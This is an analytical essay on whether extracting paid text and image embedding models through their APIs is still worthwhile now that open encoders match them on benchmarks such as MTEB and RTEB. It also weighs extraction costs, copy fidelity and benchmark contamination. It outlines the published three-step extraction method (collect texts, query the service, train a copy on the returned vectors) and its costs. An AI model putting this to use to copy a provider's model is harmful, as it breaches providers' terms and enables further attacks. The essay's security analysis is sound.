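# Does stealing embedding models still matter when open encoders match paid ones?

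## What an embedding service sells and what extraction copies

An encoder, or embedding model, is a machine-learning model that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers of fixed length. This list, called an embedding or vector, gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Training pushes inputs with similar meanings towards similar vectors, so a computer can judge how related two texts are by how close their vectors are. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings*, the vector for "canine companions say" is closer to the one for "woof" than to the one for "meow", although the phrase shares no words with either.

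Several companies sell access to encoders. The customer sends a text, and the company runs the model on its own machines and returns the vector. The weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay with the company. OpenAI's customer guide, *Vector embeddings*, describes a typical offer. OpenAI bills by the token (a word or piece of a word) and returns 1,536 or 3,072 numbers per text, depending on the model. A dollar pays for roughly 9,600 pages with the larger model and 62,500 with the smaller. Newer services take more than text. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a Google encoder that places text, images, video, audio and documents in one vector space.

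A customer of an embedding service can use the vectors it returns to train a close copy of its encoder. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues showed this for image encoders in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022). Tamber, Xian and Lin did the same to the paid text encoders of OpenAI and Cohere for under $300 in *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024). Encoders that anyone can download now match the paid ones on public tests, which raises the question of why anyone would still steal a paid one.

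### How an encoder ranks documents

Search is the use that matters most here. A search system embeds every document once and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the system embeds it with the same encoder and sorts the documents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and a document vector *d*:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries.

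Suppose an encoder returned only two numbers, and for the query "my dog barks all night" it returned (0.8, 0.6). Four documents, with invented vectors, then rank like this:

| Document | Vector | Cosine with the query | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming a noisy puppy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | yes |
| Laying bark on garden paths | (1, 0) | 0.80 | no |
| Why terriers howl when left alone | (0, 1) | 0.60 | yes |
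| Library opening hours | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | no |

The puppy page scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and comes first, as it should. The gardening page comes second, which is a mistake. To put a number on such mistakes, researchers mostly use nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result contributes its relevance *g*, discounted by how far down the list it sits, and the total is divided by the best total that any ordering could reach:

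$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the ideal order}}$$

With *g* = 1 for a relevant page and 0 for any other, the relevant pages at ranks 1 and 3 contribute 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ideal order puts them at ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. The ratio is 0.92, or 92 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. If the gardening page had ranked first and the relevant pages second and third, the score would have been 69. A benchmark averages this score over many queries and collections, and real averages are much lower than the score in this example. Tamber and colleagues list 55.4 for OpenAI's encoder and 55.0 for Cohere's on the retrieval part of MTEB, a public set of tests for embedding models.

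Retrieval-augmented generation uses the same ranking step. *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026) recommends Google's encoder for this, among other uses. A search system picks the passages closest to a user's question and pastes them into the prompt of a language model, which writes its answer from them. The model can then use facts absent from its training data, and the prompt takes fewer tokens than one containing every passage. The answer also depends on the encoder. If the system passes on only the top two results in the table, the language model gets a page about garden paths but not the one about terriers.

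### Three steps to a copy

Extraction means training a copy of a hidden model from its answers to queries. To copy an encoder, the thief first collects texts. Tamber and colleagues took theirs from MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million web passages and 809,000 search queries. The thief then sends the texts to the service and stores each vector it returns beside its text. Finally, the thief trains their own model on these pairs until it returns nearly the same vector as the service for the same text. The thief doesn't need to know how the target encoder works inside. Tamber and colleagues started from BERT, an older open language model whose smaller version produces vectors of 768 numbers, and added one linear layer to expand them to the 3,072 numbers that OpenAI's model produces.

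Training needs a measure of how wrong the copy still is. Theirs was the average cosine similarity with the sign reversed. If *t<sub>i</sub>* is the target's vector for text *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* the copy's, the loss over *n* texts is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i\cdot s_i}{\|t_i\|\,\|s_i\|}$$

Suppose the target returns (0.6, 0.8) for the puppy page and the half-trained copy returns (1, 0). That text contributes −0.6 to the loss. If training moves the copy's vector to (0.8, 0.6), the contribution drops to −0.96, and it reaches −1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The services return vectors of length 1, and the copy's vectors can be scaled to match, so vectors that point in the same direction are identical in every number.

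The formula contains no relevance judgements, so the thief does not have to know which passage answers which query, or how the company trained its encoder to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. To the extent that the copy reproduces the vectors, it also reproduces the ranking. Methods for copying image encoders follow the same outline, with refinements. For instance, in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) query the target with several altered crops of each picture and train the copy towards the average of the returned vectors, because the vector for any single crop may represent the whole picture poorly.

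Most earlier work on extraction dealt with classifiers, which return a label such as "dog", sometimes with a probability for each possible label. A label from a list of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and every dog photograph gets the same one. A vector of a thousand numbers gives each photograph its own position relative to all the others. A simplified embedding service might multiply *k* known features of the input by a hidden table of weights to produce 1,024 numbers. Each answer would supply 1,024 equations, one for every row of the table, and *k* suitably different queries would be enough to solve for all the weights. If the service returned only the position of the largest number, each answer would just rule out some possible tables, and recovering the weights would take many more queries.

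Real encoders are not linear, so nobody solves for their weights this way, but the advantage seems to remain. Dziedzic and colleagues, who worked with image encoders that return 2,048 numbers, hypothesized that this greater leakage makes encoders easier to extract than classifiers, and then listed it among their findings. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, found that extracting classifiers also worked better when the service returned the full set of probabilities than when it returned only the predicted class. The gain probably doesn't grow in proportion to the vector's length, though. OpenAI says customers can cut its larger encoder's vectors from 3,072 numbers to 256 and still get better results than from an older encoder that returns 1,536, so the later numbers must add much less than the early ones.

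### What the thief wants from it

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how well it does the task, from its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the target's outputs. Repeating the target's mistakes raises a copy's fidelity but lowers its accuracy. The paper's definitions concern classifiers, where fidelity means agreeing on the label. For an encoder, accuracy is the copy's nDCG@10 or its score on some other task, and fidelity is the similarity between its vectors and the target's for the same inputs.

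With encoders, the gap can be wider than a few shared mistakes. If a second encoder produced every vector in the table above, including the query's, rotated by ninety degrees, the angles between them would stay the same, so it would rank the four documents in the same order and score the same 92. Its fidelity to the first encoder would be zero, because the two encoders' vectors for every input would be at right angles. Its query vector would be (−0.6, 0.8), and in a search of the first encoder's stored document vectors, the library's opening hours would rank first with a cosine of 1. Two encoders can therefore have equal benchmark scores without agreeing on a single vector.

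Which sense matters depends on who is stealing the model. A customer may want to stop paying per token. Tamber and colleagues add that a copy keeps private texts off the provider's machines, can be tuned to the customer's needs and may answer faster. They also mention that competitors could use a copy as a shortcut to a product. Accuracy is normally enough for both customers and competitors, but a customer who has already stored a large collection of the target's vectors needs a copy that produces compatible ones.

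Other attackers copy a model to prepare a further attack, which Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance. The attacker can inspect the copy and experiment on it without limit, then use the results against the real system. Tamber and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a stolen encoder to write passages that rank higher than they deserve, in the hope that the original will rank them just as high. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks, Wang and Luan (2026) list the recovery of training data among the things that a successful extraction makes possible. A copy that ranks documents well but in its own vector space may be of little help for these purposes. The attacker needs fidelity to the target on the inputs under attack, which can be quite unlike the web passages used in training.

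### The argument that theft has stopped mattering

A search found no author who states the full case for dismissing extraction, so the premises below are a reconstruction.

1. The harm of extraction is that someone gets a good encoder without paying to develop it.
2. Open encoders are as good as the paid ones.
3. Downloading an open encoder costs less than stealing a paid one.
4. A copy has no other use.

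If open encoders match paid ones, extracting a paid encoder would no longer do harm worth preventing. Someone who only wants good search results can download an open encoder for free, so the provider may well lose that customer without any theft. Running costs give little reason to prefer a stolen copy, since it needs the same hardware as an open encoder of the same size. Licensing might give a competitor a reason, because the terms of some open encoders forbid commercial use.

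The premise about harm is widely shared. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, describe the likely thief as a user trying to avoid the cost of developing a model. Jagielski and colleagues cite 61,000 dollars for a single training run of a language model with 340 million parameters, and note that finding the right design often costs more than the final run. Dziedzic and colleagues put the cost of training a large BERT model at upwards of a million dollars. Theft saves that money only if the thief would otherwise have to build an encoder, which is no longer the case once an equally good one can be downloaded.

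*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a published defence of the sceptical view. It calls the practical threat of extraction "often exaggerated" because the thief's costs are comparable to the developer's. Its example is a standard set of 60,000 small images, which would cost about 2,400 dollars to label commercially. A thief who knows nothing about the data and sends 20 million synthetic queries saves money only if the service charges less than 0.00012 dollars per answer. A thief who already has 3,000 suitable images breaks even at 80 cents per answer, but is then using the target as little more than a labelling service. So the thief must either pay for a vast number of queries or already have much of what the developer started with.

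This lends only limited support to the argument about encoders. Shafran and colleagues studied classifiers, and the cost they compare with theft is mostly that of labels, which the self-supervised encoders that Dziedzic and colleagues attacked do not need. Suitable inputs for a general-purpose text encoder are also easy to find, as the use of MS MARCO shows. Shafran and colleagues compare stealing a model only with building one, not with using a free model of equal quality, and they explicitly exclude attacks that aim at fidelity. Atli and colleagues, whose subtitle asks whether extraction is a "real threat or boogeyman", studied whether it could succeed against complex models and concluded that a realistic adversary could manage it. They did not examine whether success was worth having.

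Tamber and colleagues note that Merrick and colleagues had built an open encoder, Arctic-Embed, from the smaller BERT model. It scored 55.1 on the same retrieval tests, between the scores of the two paid encoders that Tamber and colleagues were about to copy. They took this as a sign that BERT was a capable enough starting point for a copy. They could equally have asked what purpose a copy would serve, but they did not.

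The remaining premise, that a copy has no other use, is false as it stands, given the attacks that Jagielski and colleagues and others describe. But a defender of the argument can repair it by claiming instead that an open encoder would serve any other use equally well. If manipulated passages prepared on a downloaded model fool the target as often as those prepared on a copy, the attacker gains nothing by stealing. Jagielski and colleagues argue that a higher-fidelity copy makes such attacks more effective, because more of the prepared inputs also work on the target. However, their point is about classifiers. To count against the repaired premise, it would have to hold for encoders, and the copy would have to work better than a free download.

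## How closely open encoders match paid ones on public leaderboards

Open encoders largely match paid ones on public tests of text search, where they now take most of the top places. But several paid encoders score a few points higher than open ones on test data that developers could not download. There is much less evidence about encoders that handle images as well as text.

### What the leaderboards measure

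Most comparisons of text encoders rely on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which tests each encoder on existing datasets and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. The current English version has 41 datasets covering seven types of task, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). Besides search, the tasks include classification, where a simple program sorts texts into categories using only their vectors, and clustering, where it groups them without knowing the categories.

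Each type of task has its own metric. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), which uses the same metrics as MTEB, lists nDCG@10 for retrieval, accuracy for classification and V-measure for clustering. V-measure compares the groups found with the true ones. The headline score averages these metrics, so it can be high even when an encoder is mediocre at search. Averaging such different metrics also makes it hard to test whether a small lead is statistically significant, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* points out.

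*MMTEB* (2025) introduced a much larger multilingual version, built by a community of researchers. Its main leaderboard covers 131 tasks of nine types in more than 250 languages. One of the added types is bitext mining, finding a sentence's translation among many sentences in another language.

RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, tests only search and scores it with nDCG@10. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced it in October with datasets in 20 languages, many of them from law, finance, healthcare and programming. Some datasets are small. One has 50 queries about 197 Indian statutes, so its score falls by 2 points if the results for a single query go from perfect to useless. Unlike MTEB, RTEB was designed to keep some of its datasets private so that developers could not train on them.

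### Votes and averages

The multilingual leaderboard ranks encoders by a Borda count, a voting method that treats every task as a voter. In the standard version, an encoder gets one vote on each task for every other encoder it beats. With *N* encoders and *T* tasks, the total for encoder *m* is

$$B(m)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(N-r_t(m)\bigr)$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>(m)* is its rank on task *t*. The result can differ from the order of the mean scores, as in this invented case:

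| Encoder | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| B | 69 | 69 | 81 | 73 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A wins two tasks by one point each, and B wins the third by eleven. The mean reflects the size of each win, but the votes depend only on the order of the scores. The votes also depend on which other encoders are included. If two more encoders joined, each scoring 50, 50 and 75, B would have ten votes and A nine, although their own scores had not changed.

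Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, defend the vote count on the ground that very high scores on a few tasks can lift a mean without showing that an encoder is good in general. They work at NVIDIA, whose encoder led on votes but not on the mean, though the vote count was already the leaderboard's official rule. The top of the table for 21 October 2025 looked like this:

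| Encoder | Access | Votes | Mean, 131 tasks | Mean, retrieval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b (NVIDIA) | open | 39,573 | 69.46 | 68.69 |
| gemini-embedding-001 (Google) | paid | 39,368 | 68.37 | 67.71 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | open | 39,364 | 70.58 | 70.88 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (Alibaba) | open | 39,100 | 69.45 | 69.60 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (Alibaba) | open | 37,419 | 64.34 | 64.65 |

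If the leaderboard uses the standard count, NVIDIA's encoder beat an average of about 302 others per task, while Google's encoder and the largest Qwen encoder each beat about 300.5. The 200-vote lead that Babakhin and colleagues call significant therefore amounts to about 1.5 places per task among more than 300 encoders.

The four-vote gap between Google's encoder and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is effectively a tie, and a few new entries could reverse it. The Qwen encoder has higher average scores in eight of the nine task types, all except multilabel classification, in which one text can belong to several categories. In retrieval, it leads Google's encoder by 3.17 points, and the other two large open encoders in the table also beat Google's. Open and paid encoders therefore appear to have been level on votes in October 2025, with the open ones ahead in retrieval. Google's was the only paid encoder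 in the top ten.

### How open encoders caught up

Judging by their MTEB scores, open encoders had caught up with paid ones by 2024. That year, the open encoder Arctic-Embed was level on MTEB's retrieval tasks with the paid encoders that Tamber and colleagues copied. NVIDIA also announced that its open encoder NV-Embed had set a record of 69.32 across the 56 tasks that MTEB then contained. That score isn't comparable with the similar ones in the table above, which come from different tasks.

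Later tests make the parity of 2024 look weaker. Octen, a developer of open encoders, published a table of RTEB results that its model page dates to January 2026. In that table, NV-Embed-v2, the successor to the record holder, averages 62.03, against 65.67 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. NV-Embed-v2 had led on MTEB's tasks, but it trails OpenAI's encoder on RTEB, which neither developer had targeted. Language may explain part of the gap, since RTEB is multilingual by default, and a reader commenting on Hugging Face's announcement observed that English-only encoders tend to do worse on RTEB's private datasets.

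Alibaba released the Qwen3-Embedding family in June 2025. Willison, in *Qwen3 Embedding*, noted that the models were the highest-scoring open encoders on MTEB and that the smallest was a file of only 639 megabytes. In the January table, Qwen3-Embedding-8B averages 75.47 on RTEB, almost ten points more than OpenAI's encoder and about half a point less than Google's gemini-embedding-001. The best paid encoder there, Voyage AI's voyage-3-large, scores 78.12. Octen's own 8B model, a Qwen encoder that it trained further, comes first with 80.45. The premise therefore treats paid encoders too broadly, since open encoders were by then far ahead of OpenAI's but only roughly level with Google's and Voyage's.

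NVIDIA released another open encoder in July 2026, and *Nemotron-3-Embed-8B-BF16* (2026) claims the best performance on the multilingual RTEB leaderboard as of 16 July, with an average of 78.46 on 16 public tasks. Six months earlier, however, Octen had reported 79.53 on the public tasks for its 8B model. Both claims could be true if the leaderboard ranks models by votes or its set of tasks has changed, but NVIDIA compares its encoder only with two smaller ones of its own, which doesn't settle the question. A smaller new NVIDIA encoder, with about a billion parameters (learned numbers), scores 72.38. Google's gemini-embedding-001 scored 72.18 on the public tasks in Octen's table. If the tasks are the same, an open encoder that fits on modest hardware now matches a paid one that ranked second on the multilingual leaderboard nine months earlier.

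Neither developer's table includes Gemini Embedding 2, Google's newer service. The public scores therefore show only that open encoders match or beat the previous generation of paid ones. The paid encoders may have moved ahead again.

Some paid services are built on open encoders. *Ingot-8B-R3* is a closed service that adds specialist components and a proprietary routing method to the open Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Its self-reported average on the English MTEB is 75.98. A thief could download the base model for free and would lack only the additions. Jina AI trained a small open encoder, *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), partly to imitate the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-4B. This is much the same procedure as extraction, applied to a model that anyone may download. Jina AI reports a score of 67.7 on MMTEB for the encoder, which has 677 million parameters. Google's encoder had 68.37 in October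 2025.

### What the licences allow

An open encoder can replace a paid one only if its license allows the intended use. NVIDIA limited NV-Embed, which held the leaderboard record in 2024, to noncommercial use, so a company could study it but not build a product on it.

The current leaders have less restrictive licences. Alibaba released the Qwen3 encoders under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use, and Octen used the same licence for the models it derived from them. NVIDIA says its July 2026 encoder is ready for commercial use under the OpenMDW licence. A company that chooses by ranking alone could still pick a model whose licence forbids commercial use, but it no longer has to accept much lower scores to get a permissive licence.

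Even in 2024, an open encoder's noncommercial licence was a weak reason to steal a paid encoder instead. A company willing to break a provider's terms by training a copy could as easily have broken the open encoder's licence, without paying for any queries. The licence would matter mainly to a company that thought a copy was harder to trace than a downloaded model.

### Training close to the tests

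A leaderboard score can overstate how well an encoder will work elsewhere. Many benchmark datasets have separate training and test sets. An encoder trained on the training set learns what queries and documents from that source look like, even though it hasn't seen the test questions. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) warns that this can raise scores indirectly, and that large web collections used in earlier training may contain the test data itself. InfoQ's report on RTEB (2025) calls the resulting difference between public benchmark and production results a "generalization gap".

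MTEB's leaderboard tries to show how much encoders have trained on benchmark data by listing a "zero-shot" percentage, the share of a benchmark that lies outside an encoder's declared training data. Hugging Face says people often recommend encoders with slightly lower scores but a higher zero-shot percentage. But the measure depends on what developers disclose and typically counts only the training part of each dataset.

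Babakhin and colleagues removed most of the data that came from MTEB before training their encoder. NVIDIA's later encoder leads RTEB, and its training data overlaps more with that test. Its listed training datasets include MIRACL, FinQA, JaQuAD and APPS, which are also among the public test sets announced for RTEB. NVIDIA does not state which parts of them it used, so the encoder may not have been trained on the test questions. But familiarity with the datasets could still raise its scores. Gains of ten points on each of four tasks would raise a 16-task average by 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Google's encoder on the multilingual leaderboard.

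Octen targeted the benchmark more openly. It generated millions of training pairs for the four fields that RTEB emphasises and, by its own account, covered all 20 of the benchmark's languages. This isn't improper, and an encoder trained that way might suit a hospital or law firm. But first place on RTEB is better evidence of performance in those fields and languages than of performance in search generally.

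Contamination may inflate the scores of paid encoders as much as those of open ones. Developers of open encoders often publish lists of their training data, which outsiders can check against the tests. Makers of paid encoders usually publish much less, and Google or Voyage may have trained on the same datasets. Finding test data in an open encoder's training set is therefore poor evidence that its score is more inflated than a paid encoder's. Only hidden test data can show which score is more inflated.

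An encoder can do well on a fixed test and badly in use for other reasons. Users vary their requests more than organisations vary their collections, so HTEB transforms the queries in MTEB's retrieval tasks and leaves the documents unchanged. No public benchmark contains a particular company's own files, on which encoders could rank quite differently.

### RTEB's private datasets

RTEB was meant to provide the hidden test. Its launch list had 20 open datasets and 13 private ones. Only MTEB's maintainers could run encoders on the private datasets, and they promised not to publish models trained on that data. According to Hugging Face, if an encoder scored significantly lower on the private datasets than on the open ones, that would suggest overfitting, meaning the encoder was fitted too closely to the public tests.

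The table that Octen published gives both averages for 18 encoders. These are eight of them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Encoder | Access | Public tasks | Private tasks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | open | 79.53 | 81.57 | 2.04 |
| voyage-3-large | paid | 74.34 | 82.77 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | open | 73.10 | 78.38 | 5.28 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | paid | 72.18 | 80.75 | 8.57 |
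| voyage-3.5 | paid | 71.39 | 81.02 | 9.63 |
| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | paid | 65.34 | 79.43 | 14.09 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | paid | 61.10 | 71.30 | 10.20 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | open | 58.05 | 66.91 | 8.86 |

All 18 encoders score higher on the private tasks than on the public ones, so the private tasks must be easier. The warning sign of overfitting is therefore a smaller gain than other encoders make, rather than a drop. Most encoders gain more than eight points, while Octen's model gains two. Octen argues that such similar scores prove its model has not overfitted, but a gain that small is closer to what overfitting to the public half would produce.

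The private tasks also change the comparison between open and paid encoders. Octen's encoder beats the best paid one by about five points on the public tasks but trails by 1.2 on the private ones. Qwen3-Embedding-8B goes from almost eight points ahead of Cohere's encoder to one point behind it. An encoder with a high public score has less room to rise, but that can't fully explain the change. Google's encoder and both of Voyage's scored within two points of Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the public tasks, and their scores rose by at least three points more than Qwen's on the private ones.

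Overfitting is one possible reason, and the choice of subjects is another. At launch, five of the 20 public datasets were about programming, compared with two of the 13 private ones, so heavy training on code would help an encoder more on the public datasets. Older open encoders also rise steeply, which suggests that recent open encoders differ from all the others more than open encoders differ from paid ones.

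A third explanation, from Octen, is that some participants could see the private datasets. Octen complained to the maintainers that certain encoders' advantage was concentrated on those datasets, and it says that core members of MTEB acknowledged a structural problem. Octen was competing for first place, so it had a stake in the matter. It does not name the participants, but there was at least some overlap between the benchmark and a provider. One Hugging Face profile lists the article announcing RTEB and membership of both Voyage AI and the benchmark's organisation. This is not evidence that anyone tuned an encoder on the private data, and privileged access for Voyage would not explain the equally large rise of Google's encoder.

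The maintainers have since temporarily removed the "Private" column from the leaderboard, according to a note on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* that links to an announcement but gives no reason. They probably did so because of the complaint about access, since Octen reports that the community had begun to discuss such a step in response to it. NVIDIA's July 2026 score is therefore based only on public tasks, and readers can no longer check whether its lead would hold on the private ones.

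The maintainers assembled several of the private datasets from public material, according to Hugging Face's descriptions. One comes from TAT-QA, a collection of questions about financial tables and text, which NVIDIA also used to train its new encoder. So a developer can prepare a model for a private test without having seen the test or knowing that it exists.

Testing encoders on data newer than their training cut-offs avoids the suspicion that they trained on the test, without keeping the test secret. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) tested two Gemini encoders and three open ones on SKILLRET, a benchmark of 4,997 queries released after the training cut-offs of all five. The paper studies a method for improving query vectors, but the same design would also suit comparing open and paid encoders. The protection lasts only until developers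 train their next models, because the new training data may include the benchmark.

The available evidence suggests that the best paid encoders may have been one to four points ahead of the best open ones on unfamiliar text at the start of 2026. On that estimate, open encoders fell slightly short of Google's and Voyage's services but matched OpenAI's. Stealing a leading paid encoder would still gain a thief little, and only if the copy were accurate enough to preserve those few points.

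### Images and mixed documents

The leaderboards above mostly don't test what distinguishes the newest paid services. RTEB tests only text, while Gemini Embedding 2 also accepts images, video and audio. MTEB has started to widen its scope, and the subtitle of Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* describes evaluation "for more than just text".

In *How to Choose the Best Embedding Model for RAG in 2026*, Zilliz, which sells a vector database, tested ten encoders from 2025 and 2026 on four tasks: finding images from a text query, finding documents in another language, locating facts in long documents, and staying accurate when the vectors are shortened. No encoder was best at all four. Zilliz judged Gemini Embedding 2 the best overall, but Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL-2B, an encoder for text and images, beat the paid services at matching text with images.

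This gives the premise some support, though it is a single test by Zilliz, which has its own product to promote. Zilliz also justifies the test by claiming that MTEB covers only single-language search, which is wrong at least for the multilingual version. An open encoder seems to be a real alternative for searching pictures. The result does not extend to video and audio, so a customer who needs all of these in one vector space has less reason to think an open encoder would do as well.

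Many documents that look multimodal don't need a multimodal encoder. Babakhin and colleagues point out that users often convert scanned pages and invoices to text and embed that. NVIDIA tested its July 2026 encoder this way on eight datasets from ViDoRe V3, a benchmark of visual documents, and reports an average score of 60.60. The conversion loses whatever a chart or photograph shows without words, so an encoder that takes the page image as input should have an advantage there.

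There are also strong open encoders for images. Meta's DINOv3 learns from images without labels or captions, so its vectors are suited to comparing images with each other. Google's SigLIP 2 learns to match images with their captions, so it can search images by text. Researchers usually test such models on tasks like classifying images or marking the objects in them. Those scores can't be compared with a paid service's retrieval scores, so they don't show whether the open models match paid ones. Still, the quality of the open models makes it less likely that anyone would need to steal a general-purpose image encoder.

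## What stealing an encoder costs and how good the copy is

Downloading an open text encoder costs less than copying a paid one and probably gives better search results, because copies lose accuracy. The copies that Tamber and colleagues made scored about six points below the paid encoders.

### The bill for a text encoder

Tamber and colleagues chose two companies' then-flagship encoders to copy: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, at 13 cents per million tokens, and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, at 10 cents. They removed near-duplicate passages from MS MARCO, set aside 500,000 texts to check progress and trained on the remaining 8.7 million. They estimate that the vectors for all these texts cost $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere. The thief pays this only once, because the stored vectors can be reused in each of the 40 to 50 training passes through the data.

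Each copy started from one of two sizes of BERT. The large version, with 340 million parameters, took 268 hours to train on a single graphics processor (GPU), which cost about $198 at a rental price of 74 cents an hour. The base version, with 110 million parameters, took 104 hours and cost about $77. The total cost of a copy ranged from $145 for a BERT-base copy of Cohere's encoder to $286 for a BERT-large copy of OpenAI's.

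These sums are small for a company but not for every customer. At OpenAI's price, $286 buys vectors for 2.2 billion tokens, more than three times the text in the whole experiment. A customer with fewer tokens to embed would save money by paying OpenAI, even before counting the cost of running the copy.

### How much the copies lose

Tamber and colleagues tested the copies on BEIR, a benchmark of search tasks that range from biomedical questions to news. They let the copy encode the queries, the documents or both, and left the rest to the target. These are the average nDCG@10 scores for the BERT-large copies on 17 datasets:

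| Who encodes what | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target encodes everything | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Copy encodes only queries | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| Copy encodes only documents | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Copy encodes everything | 47.1 | 46.7 |

A thief who uses the copy to encode both queries and documents scores 5.7 points below Cohere's encoder and 5.8 below OpenAI's. Using the copy for one and the original for the other loses less, because the copy's errors then affect only one side of each comparison. With Cohere's encoder, almost all the loss comes from the documents, so a copy that encodes only queries comes within a point of the original. This helps a customer who has already stored the original's document vectors. With OpenAI's encoder, a copy that encodes only queries still loses 5.1 points.

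*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes the copies as preserving most of the retrieval performance, which is fair, since both keep 89 per cent of the target's score. But competing encoders are often only a few points apart, so losing 11 per cent is enough to make a copy rank well below the target on a leaderboard.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. On web-search queries from MS MARCO, the only source of the copies' training texts, the Cohere copy scored 71.8, slightly above the original's 71.1. On FEVER, which tests finding evidence about factual claims, the copy scored 70.7 and the original 89.0. Tamber and colleagues suggest that training on more varied text might improve the copies. The vectors for that text would cost little, but nobody knows how much of the gap they would close.

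Some of the loss comes from the order of the results. The Cohere copy put 61.6 per cent of the relevant documents in its first hundred results, against 64.3 per cent for the original. A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate document together and reorders the results, could recover part of the loss. It would also improve an open encoder's results.

### Fewer texts and a lucky guess

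Most of a copy's quality comes from a small part of the data. Tamber and colleagues trained BERT-base copies on samples of different sizes and tested them on the MS MARCO web-search queries:

| Training texts | Cohere copy | OpenAI copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Target's own score | 71.1 | 71.7 |

The smallest Cohere copy comes within four points of the original on familiar text. Training it took about six hours, so the whole theft would have cost less than $10, including vectors for the texts set aside for checking. A limit on how many texts a customer may embed would therefore have to be very strict to prevent a rough copy.

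Cohere's encoder was easier to steal than OpenAI's. A copy of Cohere's trained on 100,000 texts beat a copy of OpenAI's trained on 400,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its encoder from BERT, which they also used for the copies. Cohere's published tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was of the BERT type. The encoder's limit of 512 tokens per text and its vector length of 1,024 also fit BERT large. A thief who guesses the starting model correctly may find the target easier to copy. But this compares only two encoders, and they also differ in other ways. For example, OpenAI's vectors are three times as long.

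Cohere had also made theft cheaper by publishing its vectors for MS MARCO and the BEIR datasets for researchers. A thief could have downloaded these as training data and paid only for computer time.

Tamber and colleagues then tried to copy both encoders at once. They joined each text's two vectors end to end, giving 4,096 numbers, and trained a BERT-large model to reproduce the result. Both services return vectors of length 1, so the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the separate cosines:

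$$\cos(q,d)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(q_C\cdot d_C+q_O\cdot d_O\right)$$

where *C* marks Cohere's vectors and *O* marks OpenAI's. If one encoder wrongly puts a document close to a query and the other doesn't, the average reduces the mistake. On six test sets, the joined vectors averaged 62.6, better than Cohere's 59.1 or OpenAI's 60.2 alone. The copy of both scored 57.7, ahead of the copies of one encoder (56.7 and 55.0) but behind either original. So even with two paid teachers, the thief ended up with an encoder that was worse on average than the service that either company sold.

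### Downloading instead

The open encoder Arctic-Embed matched both targets on MTEB's retrieval tasks in 2024. It has a third as many parameters as the BERT-large copies, so it was also cheaper to run.

The scores of Arctic-Embed and the copies are not directly comparable because the MTEB and BEIR averages cover different datasets, and the two paid encoders score two to three points lower on BEIR. It is safer to compare each model with the paid encoders on the same test. Arctic-Embed scored within half a point of both, while the copies scored nearly six points below them. Training on data closer to the tests may have helped Arctic-Embed, but the copy would be the better choice only if that explained a very large share of the difference.

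The open encoder was also free to download, so in 2024 a thief would have spent up to $286 and eleven days of computing to get a larger and probably worse encoder. Stealing these two targets looks even less worthwhile now, because the open encoders of 2026 are well ahead of the OpenAI model that Tamber and colleagues copied.

A thief today would do better to copy one of the paid encoders that still lead. These appeared to score one to four points above the best open encoders on RTEB's private datasets at the start of 2026. If a copy still scored about six points below the original, as it did in 2024, it would be worse than an encoder that anyone can download. The thief would need a much more accurate copy, which might be possible by starting from a strong open encoder instead of BERT. Most of that copy's quality would then come from the free model, and the theft would add a few points at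 most.

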